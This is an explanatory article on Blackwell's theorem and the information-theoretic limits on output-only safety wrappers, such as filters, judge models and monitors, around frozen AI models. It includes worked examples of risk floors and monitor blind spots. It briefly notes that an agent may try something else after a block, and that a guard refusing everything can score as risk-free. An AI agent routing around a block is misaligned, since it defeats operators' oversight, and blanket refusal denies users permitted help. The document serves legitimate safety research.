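# Information-theoretic limits of safety wrappers on frozen AI models

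## Safety wrappers and Blackwell's theorem

A safety wrapper is a procedure that makes an AI model safer to use without altering the model itself. The model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, do not change. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually cannot change its weights, and those that can often find retraining slow and expensive, so a wrapper is a natural safety measure to try early. A theorem about comparing sources of information governs what a wrapper can achieve when it reads only the model's outputs. The mathematician and statistician David Blackwell (1919–2010) developed the theorem in papers published in 1951 and 1953. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) lists AI alignment and safety among the fields that now use it.

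Wrappers come in three kinds. A *filter* either passes an output to the user or blocks it. The simplest filter blocks any reply that contains a phrase on a banned list. A *recalibrator* changes the probabilities or scores that a model outputs. If a medical model gives a confidence of 90%, but its past answers at that confidence were right only 70% of the time, the recalibrator changes the figure to 70%. A *monitor* reads a record of the model's behaviour and sends alerts. For example, it might alert an engineer if a coding agent tries to delete a backup. Real systems combine these wrappers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes language models behind phrase lists, classifiers for harmful content, a second model that evaluates the first one's answers, and monitors that can halt a run.

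Amer and colleagues also prove a computational limit on safety wrappers, which is distinct from Blackwell's theorem. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every output that breaks the policy and pass every other output if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any given output, whether it breaks the policy. For a policy such as "never output a program that does harm when run", no such algorithm exists in general. This result concerns only perfect filtering; as Amer and colleagues stress, it puts no positive lower bound on the average error. Blackwell's theorem does concern average error, and its limit holds even for a wrapper with unlimited computing power.

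### States, signals and losses

The theorem belongs to decision theory, which studies choices made before all the facts are known. The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right choice depends. For a filter, it might be whether an answer is harmful. The *signal* is what the decision-maker observes, described by the probability of each observation in each state. An *action* is one of the available choices, here "pass" or "block". A *loss* is a number attached to each pair of action and state, large when the action is bad in that state. A *decision rule* assigns an action to every possible observation.

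A rule's *expected loss* is its average loss over everything that could happen. Write $p(\theta)$ for the probability of state $\theta$ before any observation (the *prior*), $P(x\mid\theta)$ for the probability of observing $x$ in that state, $d(x)$ for the action the rule assigns to $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\ell(d(x),\theta).$$

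An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, has a small signal that will serve for illustration. The lecture leaves its states and observations abstract. With safety labels attached, the numbers could describe a model whose answers carry a coloured mark:

| State | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

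Suppose half of all answers are harmful, and passing a harmful answer or blocking a harmless one gives a loss of 1. A filter that blocks answers marked red or amber passes 10% of the harmful answers and blocks 40% of the harmless ones, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

The choice of loss matters a great deal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which puts a guard model in front of a base model, assigns each output a risk between 0 and 1, with 0 for any policy-compliant output, and calls the average the "expected safety risk". A fixed refusal counts as compliant, so a guard that refused every request would have an expected safety risk of zero. This measure is suitable for showing that one guard is no more dangerous than another, but distinguishing a good filter from a guard that refuses everything requires a loss that also penalizes blocking harmless answers.

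### Garbling

A *garbling* of a signal is the result of processing it by a fixed rule that may involve chance but does not depend on the state. With finitely many states and observations, the signal is a matrix $P$ with one row per state, as in the table above, and the rule is a matrix $M$ with one row for each original observation and one column for each new one. Entry $M_{xy}$ is the probability of reporting $y$ after seeing $x$, so the entries of $M$ are nonnegative and each row sums to one. The garbled signal is the product $Q = PM$.

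In QuantEcon's example $M$ turns three observations into two. Under the safety labels, red always becomes "flag", green always becomes "clear", and amber becomes either one on the toss of a fair coin:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

A garbling need not involve randomness. For example, the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) garbles a pair of independent draws of a signal by dropping the second draw. An average star rating, or a language model's summary, that hides who wrote which review is also a garbling. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares readers who know the source of each report with readers who do not. In the paper's setting, which has two states and no misleading sources, readers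 who do not know the sources need more reports to learn as much, but at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ times as many, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the average source is from being useless.

$M$ must be the same in every state. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) states that a garbling "adds the same noise" whatever the state. A wrapper that reads only the model's output meets this condition because it has no other access to the state. This includes a banned-phrase list and even a highly capable judge model that receives only the answer, but not a judge that checks the answer's claims against a database, since the database is a further signal. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines a monitor of prompts as a random map from the prompt to a label, which is a matrix like $M$ when there are finitely many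 prompts and labels.

The equation $Q = PM$ relates the probabilities of two signals in each state, but it doesn't determine how the signals vary together. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the example of two noisy measurements of one quantity, where the noisier is a garbling of the other. If the noisier measurement is the better one plus extra noise, someone who has the better one learns nothing from it. If the two errors are independent, reading both gives more information than reading either alone. So a second detector that is worse than the first in every way can still be useful if its errors are independent of the first's. But when a wrapper computes its report from the model's output, the report adds no information about the state once the output is known.

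### The theorem and its proof

One signal *Blackwell-dominates* another when, for any set of actions, any loss and any prior, the best decision rule based on the first signal has an expected loss no higher than the best rule based on the second. Blackwell's theorem states that $P$ dominates $Q$ exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, so dominance across all decision problems is equivalent to the existence of a single stochastic matrix that converts $P$ into $Q$.

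H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman proposed comparing experiments by the losses they make attainable. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that an experiment dominates all its garblings and proved the converse for two states, leaving the general case open. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

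That a signal dominates its garblings takes only a few lines. Suppose $Q = PM$ and somebody has a rule that reads $Q$ and takes action $a$ with probability $\delta(a\mid y)$ after seeing $y$. A holder of the original signal can imitate it. She observes $x$, draws a $y$ for herself with the probabilities in row $x$ of $M$, and follows the rule. In state $\theta$ her expected loss is

$$\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\sum_y M_{xy}\sum_a \delta(a\mid y)\,\ell(a,\theta)=\sum_y Q(y\mid\theta)\sum_a \delta(a\mid y)\,\ell(a,\theta),$$

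which is the expected loss of the rule she copied. The two agree in every state, so they agree under every prior. Whatever the garbled signal makes possible, the original makes possible too, and she may be able to do better by not garbling at all.

Whether she does better depends on the decision. With the coloured marks, equal priors and equal losses for both kinds of error, the best filter has a loss of 0.25 whether it reads the colours or only "flag" or "clear". The coin toss on amber does no damage because amber answers are as likely to be harmful as harmless, so blocking them and passing them have the same expected loss. If the loss from a missed harmful answer rises to 4, the best filter that reads the colours still blocks red and amber, for a loss of 0.4. The best filter that reads only "flag" or "clear" blocks everything, for a loss of 0.5. It blocks even the green answers that were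 safe enough to pass, because "clear" mixes them with amber ones and the resulting one-in-four probability of harm is too high to let the answer through.

The probability of harm is 6/7 after red, 1/2 after amber and 1/7 after green. After "flag" it is 3/4, and after "clear" it is 1/4. QuantEcon proves that, in general, each belief a garbled signal can produce is a weighted average of beliefs the original could produce. Garbling therefore pulls beliefs toward the prior, and no further processing of the garbled signal can restore 6/7 or 1/7.

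The converse is harder to prove. It states that if $P$ is at least as useful as $Q$ for every decision, then there is one matrix $M$ that turns $P$ into $Q$. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, follows a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick and uses a game between a challenger and an imitator. The challenger writes a table $D$ that assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each observation of $Q$ in each state. The imitator chooses a garbling $M$ of $P$. The challenger wins the amount by which the imitator's total loss over the states exceeds that of someone who reads $Q$ itself.

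Because $P$ is at least as useful as $Q$ for every decision, the imitator has a reply to each table that loses no more than the reader of $Q$ does. That reply could differ from table to table, but the game has an equilibrium, in which a single garbling $M_0$ keeps the challenger's winnings at zero or below against every table. If $PM_0$ gave some observation in some state a higher probability than $Q$ does, the challenger could choose a table with a loss of 1 for that observation and state and 0 everywhere else. The challenger would then win a positive amount, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no entry of $PM_0$ is larger than the matching entry of $Q$. Since the rows of both matrices sum to one, the matrices are equal, and $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.

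### Signals that no one can rank

Dominance is a *partial* order, and for many pairs of signals, neither dominates the other. QuantEcon gives an example with two states, which are again given safety labels here. Half of all answers are harmful. Signal A marks every harmful answer "suspect" and splits the harmless ones evenly between "suspect" and "cleared", so a "cleared" answer is certainly harmless. Signal B marks half the harmful answers "caught" and everything else "unclear", so a "caught" answer is certainly harmful.

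An operator for whom a miss is four times as bad as a needless block should block any answer with more than a 20% chance of harm. Signal B is worthless to this operator because an "unclear" answer still has a one-in-three chance of harm, so the operator blocks everything with or without the signal. Signal A lets the operator release the answers it clears. An operator who blocks only above a 60% chance of harm gets twice as much value from B as from A. Which detector is better therefore depends on how bad a miss is relative to a needless block.

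Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, prove that two signals need not have a least upper bound, which is a signal that dominates both and is dominated by every other signal that does so. More pairs of signals become comparable if the comparison covers fewer decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* discusses an order, due to the statistician Erich Lehmann, for problems in which states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states. For example, harm may run from trivial to grave, and responses from a caution to a block. Lehmann's order ranks some pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked, but it requires an assumption about which decisions will come up.

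### Why more information can be worse for a decision

It is tempting to escape all this by measuring each signal with one number. The usual candidate is *mutual information*, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the state, where Shannon's entropy measures the uncertainty. Garbling can never raise it. If $y$ is a garbling of $x$, then

$$I(\theta;y)\le I(\theta;x).$$

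This is the *data-processing inequality*. It applies to any wrapper that reads only outputs. A longer explanation or a more confident score cannot contain more information about the state than the text the wrapper made it from.

Having at least as much mutual information with the state does not make one signal dominate another. Signals A and B each have 0.2158 nats of mutual information with the state, yet the two operators rank them differently. Entropy is one of many measures of uncertainty, and each decision problem defines its own. For the operator with the 20% threshold, only observations that bring the probability of harm below 20% have any value. Dominance requires one signal to do at least as well as the other under every such measure, not only entropy.

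A signal can have clearly more mutual information than another and still be worse for a decision, so the problem is not limited to ties like the one between A and B. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, construct an example in which the worse signal distinguishes more states. The sharp signal shows either 0 or 1, with different probabilities in each of three states. To make the blurred signal, we merge states 0 and 1 into one coarse state and then draw an observation at the average rate for that coarse state.

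| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the sharp signal shows 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chance that the blurred signal shows 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

With these probabilities the sharp signal has about twice as much mutual information with the state as the blurred one (0.454 against 0.216, in the same units as before). But the blurred signal is more useful for a decision with two actions, where one earns a reward of 1 only in state 1 and the other earns 1 only in state 2. Betting on state 1 after a blurred 0 and on state 2 after a blurred 1 earns 1/2 on average, while the best rule for the sharp signal earns 3/8. The sharp signal is more precise about state 0, where neither action earns anything, but it confuses states 1 and 2 more often. In state 1 it shows a 0 only a third of the time, against two thirds for the blurred signal.

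This example blurs the state before the signal arises, whereas a wrapper processes the signal afterwards, so the example doesn't give wrappers a way to beat the limit. No matrix $M$ turns the sharp signal into the blurred one; if one did, the imitation argument would guarantee the reader of the sharp signal at least 1/2. Processing the output never helps someone who already uses it as well as possible. The example does show that we can't judge a wrapper's input by how much information it seems to hold. The reliable test is to look for $M$. Rauh and colleagues note that for finite signals this is a linear-programming problem that computers solve easily. If no such matrix exists, one has to specify the decision and compute its loss.

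An output-only wrapper plays the role of $M$. Anything it passes on, whether a verdict, a corrected probability or a flag, is a garbling of the model's raw output, so the raw output is at least as good for every decision. A filter can still stop a harmful answer that would otherwise have reached a user, because the theorem compares the *best* use of one signal with the best use of another, and a person who acts on every answer as it arrives may be far from the best use. The remaining questions are how much safety a wrapper can gain by putting the same output to better use, and at what level of loss that improvement must stop.

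## Finding the lowest risk a wrapper can reach

The *risk floor* of a signal is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule reading the signal can reach. Statisticians call it the Bayes risk, and van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, defines it as the minimum of the expected loss over all decision rules. The minimum is easy to find because a rule can choose its action separately for each observation. The best rule takes the cheapest action for each value of the signal, and the floor is the sum of the losses that remain:

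$$\text{risk floor}=\sum_x \min_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,\ell(a,\theta).$$

To find the lowest risk a proposed wrapper can reach, one defines the state, lists what the wrapper reads, sets the losses, and picks the action with the lower expected loss for each signal value.

Someone must be able to establish the state for a sample of past answers, because the probabilities in the formula come from labelled examples. "Harmful" could mean that an answer breaks a written policy, or that a user who follows the answer gets hurt. The floor may be low under the first definition and high under the second, because it is usually easier to tell from an answer's text whether it breaks the policy than whether following it will hurt the user.

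The calculation needs an exact list of what the wrapper reads. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that anything an observer computes from what it perceives is the same for any two cases that it perceives as identical. This lemma covers verdicts and monitors' flags, and it covers randomized wrappers if the random seed counts as an input. Anyone calculating the lowest reachable risk therefore has to check which texts reach the wrapper. General-purpose judge models usually see the user's prompt and the answer, as Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, but standard templates for such judges have no place for the operator's standing instructions or the tools that the model called. Leaving an input off the list can make the calculated floor too high, and listing a text that the wrapper never receives can make it too low.

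### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful. The wrapper's only input is whether an answer's suspicion level is low, medium or high. Passing a harmful answer gives a loss of 10, blocking a safe one gives a loss of 1, and correct decisions give no loss.

| Suspicion | Probability if harmful | Probability if safe | Chance of harm | Loss from passing | Loss from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
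| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 14.3% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The last two columns give each level's contribution to the expected loss. For high suspicion, passing contributes 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.60 and blocking contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The columns add up to an expected loss per answer of 1.0 for passing everything and 0.9 for blocking everything. The best wrapper passes low-suspicion answers and blocks the rest, for an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.37.

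The same rule can be written as a threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters against poisoned documents in systems that retrieve text for a model, shows that the lowest-risk policy blocks an item when its probability of being harmful is at least $1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is how many times worse a miss is than a needless block. Here $\rho$ is 10, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. One in seven medium answers is harmful, or about 14%, so the wrapper blocks them even though most are safe.

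Without a wrapper, every answer reaches the user and the expected loss is 1.0. The wrapper cuts this loss by 0.63 without adding any information, because the output already contained the level of suspicion. A user who could read the level and knew the table would do equally well by ignoring every answer above "low", but the wrapper helps because most users don't do this.

As van Rooyen points out, the lowest loss achievable with any signal lies between two extremes. With no signal, the best fixed action gives a loss of 0.9 here, and with full knowledge of the state, the loss is 0. The three suspicion levels lower the loss to 0.37, of which 0.10 comes from harmful answers rated low and 0.27 from safe answers rated medium or high. No adjustment of the wrapper can reduce this total. If a wrapper scores well below 0.37 in a large test, either the table is wrong or the wrapper is using information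 besides the suspicion level.

### How the floor changes with the signal and the costs

Suppose the model's developer simplifies the output to two levels. Merging medium with high, so that the wrapper receives only "low" or "not low", keeps the floor at 0.37 because the best wrapper already blocks both medium and high answers. Merging low with medium, so that the wrapper receives only "high" or "not high", raises the floor to 0.49. An answer that isn't high then has a 4.7% chance of harm, which is below the threshold, so the wrapper passes all such answers, including the medium ones it used to block.

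The ranking of the two versions depends on the cost of passing a harmful answer:

| Cost of passing a harmful answer | Floor with three levels | Floor with "low or not" | Floor with "high or not" | Best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a cost of 3, the order reverses. The best wrapper with all three levels now blocks only high answers, so "high or not" does just as well, while "low or not" does no better than passing everything. Neither version therefore dominates the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes that such a reversal also means neither version is a garbling of the other.

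If an operator considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold for blocking is below a 1% chance of harm. Even answers with low suspicion have a 1.6% chance of harm, so the best wrapper blocks everything and the signal has no value. To release any answers, the operator needs a signal that can identify some with less than a 1% chance of harm. With three suspicion levels, the best wrapper passes everything when the ratio of harms is below 1.5, blocks only high answers between 1.5 and 6, blocks medium and high answers between 6 and 63, and blocks everything above 63.

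Real content moderators show a similar pattern. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares language models as moderators by their expected loss, which depends on how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest expected loss under most conditions. The smaller OLMo-2-7B did best when at most 5% of the content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and missing it was much worse than a false alarm. But the comparison uses the moderators' verdicts as given. Changing a moderator's threshold could change the ranking, so the reversals don't prove that the scores behind the verdicts are incomparable.

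When neither signal dominates, the statistician Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency* can still measure how far apart they are. It is the smallest average distance between one signal and any garbling of the other, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. To imitate "high or not" from "low or not", the best garbling reports "high" for a third of the answers that aren't low. This matches the correct rate for safe answers, 10%, but gives only 30% for harmful answers instead of 60%. Since harmful answers make up a tenth of the total, the deficiency is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If losses are never negative, van Rooyen's bound limits the rise in the floor to the deficiency times the largest loss. When the loss from harm is 3, that limit is 0.09, which is exactly the rise from 0.21 to 0.30.

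*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) introduces another measure, the *informativeness gap*. It is the largest advantage one signal has over another across all decisions, with payoffs scaled so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two states. When the signals' values are true probabilities, the gap is zero exactly when the other signal dominates. In the example, "high or not" beats "low or not" by at most 0.045, at a harm cost of 3, and "low or not" beats "high or not" by at most 0.040, at a harm cost of about 20. A developer choosing one version for many unknown operators therefore has little reason to prefer either.

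### The exogenous information frontier

The risk floor requires a cost for each error and an estimate of how common harm is. Operators often disagree about the costs, so a limit that doesn't depend on them is useful. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves one for gates that decide whether an AI agent may take an irreversible action, such as sending an email or transferring money. Let $I$ be the information that the gate reads before the action. For each miss rate $\beta$, the share of violations that the gate lets through, define $\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$ as the lowest rate of needless blocks among all rules that read $I$ and have a miss rate of at most $\beta$. Ray shows that each point on this curve is achievable by some rule, and that "no rule, ensemble, or wrapper using the same $I$" gets below it. If $I$ is a garbling of some richer information $I'$, the curve for $I'$ is no higher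 than the curve for $I$ at any $\beta$.

The proof begins with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal value is its probability in the harmful state divided by its probability in the safe state. It is 6 for high suspicion, 1.5 for medium and 1/7 for low. A higher ratio means that blocking the value prevents more harm for each safe answer blocked, so the best rule blocks the values with the highest ratios first and stops when the miss rate is within the limit. If blocking every answer with the last value would be more than necessary, the rule blocks a random share of them. The comparison with richer information uses the imitation argument from Blackwell's theorem.

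In the example, blocking only high answers misses 40% of harmful answers and needlessly blocks 10% of safe ones. Blocking medium answers as well lowers the misses to 10% but raises the needless blocks to 30%. Blocking everything misses no harmful answers but blocks every safe one. Straight lines connecting these three points and the point for passing everything form the frontier. The penalties for the two errors and the base rate only determine which point has the lowest risk. With the original penalties, that is the point with 10% misses and 30% needless blocks.

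Before anyone builds a wrapper, the frontier can show that its safety target is out of reach. Ray gives the example of a target that allows at most 5% misses and at most 10% needless blocks. With the three suspicion levels, keeping misses to 5% means blocking all medium and high answers and half of the low ones, which blocks 65% of safe answers. No wrapper that uses the same signal can meet the target.

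Richer information can lower the frontier at some miss rates but not others. Suppose a wrapper that sees only "low" or "not low" gains the ability to tell medium from high. At a miss rate of 40%, needless blocks fall from 20% to 10%. At miss rates of 10% or less, they don't fall, because any rule that strict must block all medium and high answers anyway. Under Ray's theorem, the limit strictly improves at a given miss rate only if the new information makes better error rates possible there.

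The frontier is called "exogenous" because the theorem assumes the gate doesn't affect the probabilities of its inputs. The assumption is reasonable for a filter that judges separate answers one at a time, but it fails when an agent responds to a block by trying something else.

The imitation argument also covers criteria that don't average over states. A strategy gives the probability of each action in each state, and van Rooyen observes that the original signal allows every strategy that a garbled one does, so the best strategy with the original signal is at least as good by any criterion. For example, an operator who has no idea how common harm is might minimize the larger of the expected losses on harmful and safe answers. With the three levels, the best rule then blocks all medium and high answers and 7 out of 17 low ones, for an expected loss of about 0.59 in either state, and no processing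 of the levels can bring the larger loss below that.

The same argument works when the operator may use only some strategies, such as those that satisfy a fairness rule, but the restriction can raise the floor substantially. Van Rooyen compares two signals with the same average noise. One is equally noisy for two groups, while the other is perfect for one group and twice as noisy for the other. Without restrictions, the two signals have the same floor at the chosen loss and prior. Under *equalized odds*, which requires the same error rates in both groups, the only strategies permitted for the uneven signal ignore the data. The floor for a filter that must satisfy a fairness rule therefore needs a separate calculation.

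### Testing whether a wrapper is a garbling

The floor of a signal applies to any wrapper whose report is a garbling of that signal. If the wrapper's code is open, anyone can check what it receives. A commercial moderation service may not disclose whether it searches the web or keeps a history of each user, so its customers need a test based on data.

One approach is to look for a garbling matrix, which in some cases can be done by hand. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives explicit inequalities for a special class of signals, along with the matrix that does the conversion. With two states and a two-valued signal, the inequalities mean that another signal is a garbling of the two-valued one exactly when all of the other signal's likelihood ratios lie between the two-valued signal's ratios. In the example, "low or not" has ratios of 1/7 and 3, and "high or not" has ratios of 4/9 and 6. Neither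 range contains the other, so neither signal is a garbling of the other, which agrees with the reversal in the table of costs.

Finding a matrix isn't enough to show that a *wrapper* adds nothing. A service that flags 60% of harmful answers and 10% of safe ones could be flagging every high answer, or it could be checking facts in a database, with errors unrelated to the model's suspicion level. To find out, one has to compare its flags for answers with the same level. Among medium answers, a wrapper that flags only high ones would flag nothing, while the fact-checking service would flag 60% of the harmful answers and 10% of the safe ones. In general, a report $w$ adds nothing to an output $x$ when

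$$P(w\mid x,\theta)=P(w\mid x)$$

for every state $\theta$. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a test of this condition for human judgement. It examines whether physicians' decisions contain information about patients' outcomes that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data, or just add noise to those data. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the method to test whether college advisers' actions predict students' later outcomes in ways that administrative data can't explain. To audit a wrapper, one would replace the expert with the wrapper and the recorded data with the model's output.

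Long outputs rarely repeat word for word, so in practice the test must compare similar outputs. It can pair them, swap the wrapper's verdicts within each pair, and check whether accuracy falls. A fall suggests that the wrapper has another source of information, although small differences between the paired texts can also cause one. If the test holds only the suspicion level fixed as $x$, a wrapper that reads the whole text will probably fail even if it has no outside information. The appropriate response is then to recalculate the floor with the whole text as $x$.

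### Wrappers that escape the limit

A wrapper can get below a calculated risk floor if it reads something the calculation left out. The most direct way is to give the wrapper its own facts. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that retrieved three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages did not give enough information, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge model that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. The reply was well written and cautious, and it would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned prices. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error.

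Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on 1,100 human-labelled claims, with and without the source document. They scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad claims that a judge flags and the share of good claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On these claims, giving a judge the document helped far more than switching to a more expensive judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The paper acknowledges that three similar scores don't establish a limit for all possible judges.

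A wrapper can also look up facts itself. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a judge that first relies on what it learned in training, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and gives no verdict if it is still uncertain. They set its thresholds so that at most 20% of its verdicts would be wrong. Within that limit, Qwen3-8B could judge only 7% of another Qwen3-8B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, without web access, and 82% with it.

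Human reviewers are another source of information. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* includes "escalate" as a third action with its own loss. Suppose that in the worked example each review adds a loss of 0.5 and the reviewer is always right. The best policy passes answers with a low suspicion level and sends the rest for review, for an expected loss of 0.28. This is below the floor of 0.37 because the reviewer has information that the suspicion level doesn't include.

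Extra facts lower the lowest risk a wrapper can reach, but the wrapper may fail to use them well. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judge models reference answers deliberately changed to conflict with what the models had learned in training. The judges often graded by what they had learned, even though their task was to grade against the reference.

A wrapper can also get below the floor for a narrow signal, such as a suspicion level, if it sees the prompt and is able to answer it. If the prompt is a multiplication problem, a calculator can check the model's answer however confident or suspicious it looks. The floor for the prompt and the answer together is already zero, because the two texts determine whether the answer is correct. Whether a real wrapper gets near zero depends on how well it can check answers.

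The evidence suggests that models that are better at solving problems are usually better at checking answers too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, including GPT-4o, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The strength of this link depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On easy problems greater ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a certain threshold. Stronger models also made errors that were harder to detect, so a wrapper's judge that works well on one frozen model may miss more of a better model's errors. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern may still hold.

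Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. As Zhou and colleagues note, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them was very difficult. A wrapper for such a task can be far weaker than the model it checks.

A wrapper can do worse when given the prompt if it treats its own wrong answer as correct. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge without source material on a set of factual questions. It flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when given the question and 20% when given only the answer. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down any that disagreed, though the instructions were also worded differently in the two conditions. An ideal decision-maker could have ignored the question, so the question cannot have raised the lowest reachable risk, and the extra errors came from how the judge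 used it.

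## Deciding whether to recalibrate

In the worked example, the best wrapper reaches a loss of 0.37 by using the true frequency of harmful answers at each suspicion level. A model's own probabilities rarely match these frequencies. Suppose the model outputs a probability of harm with every answer: 0.01 at low suspicion, 0.05 at medium and 0.20 at high. A filter that uses these numbers unchanged and blocks above the correct threshold of 1/11, about 0.09, blocks only the high answers. Its expected loss is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.49. The true probabilities are about 0.016, 0.143 and 0.40. If a recalibrator replaces the model's figures with these, the filter also blocks the medium answers, and the loss falls to 0.37.

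Recalibration can't reduce risk below 0.37, the floor for the three levels. Recalibrating takes little effort, so it helps to know beforehand how much of a model's loss it can remove.

### Three sources of loss

A *proper scoring rule* is a loss for probability forecasts that rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance of harm is 30% expects the lowest loss from saying 30%. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(S-Y)^2$, where $S$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one.

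Let $C$ be the actual frequency of harm among answers with the same score, and let $Q$ be the probability of harm given everything that one could read about the case, such as the full text of the prompt and the answer. The average Brier score then has three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

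This follows from writing $S-Y$ as $(S-C)+(C-Q)+(Q-Y)$ and squaring it. The cross term between $S-C$ and $C-Q$ averages to zero because, among answers with the same score, $S-C$ is constant and $Q$ averages to $C$. The cross terms involving $Q-Y$ average to zero because, among cases with the same text, $S$, $C$ and $Q$ are constant and $Y$ averages to $Q$.

A recalibrator replaces $S$ with a function $g(S)$. The same derivation works with $g(S)$ in place of $S$ and with $C$ and $Q$ unchanged, so miscalibration becomes $E[(g(S)-C)^2]$. The best recalibrator sets $g(S)=C$, which reduces miscalibration to zero. No recalibrator can reduce grouping loss or irreducible uncertainty, because neither term depends on $g$.

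In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a version of this identity for every proper scoring rule. They illustrate grouping loss with an event that has a 90% chance in half of cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time overall, but it gives both kinds of case the same prediction. Grouping loss makes up 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

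The worked example can also have grouping loss. Suppose a third of the medium answers give drug doses, and all the harmful medium answers are among them. The true risk is then 3/7 for medium answers about doses and zero for the other medium answers, but all of them get a score of 0.05. If the text gives no further information about the risk of the low and high answers, the model's Brier score of 0.0794 consists of 0.0078 from miscalibration, 0.0086 from grouping loss and 0.0630 from irreducible uncertainty. A filter that also used the topic could pass the safe medium answers, which make up 14% of all answers, and its expected loss would be 0.23 instead of 0.37.

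Someone who reads only the text cannot reduce the "irreducible" part, but Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that richer data can lower it too. For example, a pharmacy database might show which doses are dangerous even if the text does not.

### The same ranking with different decisions

A strictly increasing recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order. If it maps 0.05 to 0.143, blocking every answer with a new score of at least 0.143 blocks the same answers as blocking every answer with an old score of at least 0.05. Each threshold on the new scores has the same detection rate and false-alarm rate as the corresponding threshold on the old scores, so the ROC curve does not change.

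Recalibration can still improve the filter's decisions because the losses fix its threshold at 1/11. With the raw scores, this threshold puts the filter at the point on the curve with 40% misses and 10% needless blocks. Recalibration moves it to the point with 10% misses and 30% needless blocks, which has a lower expected loss.

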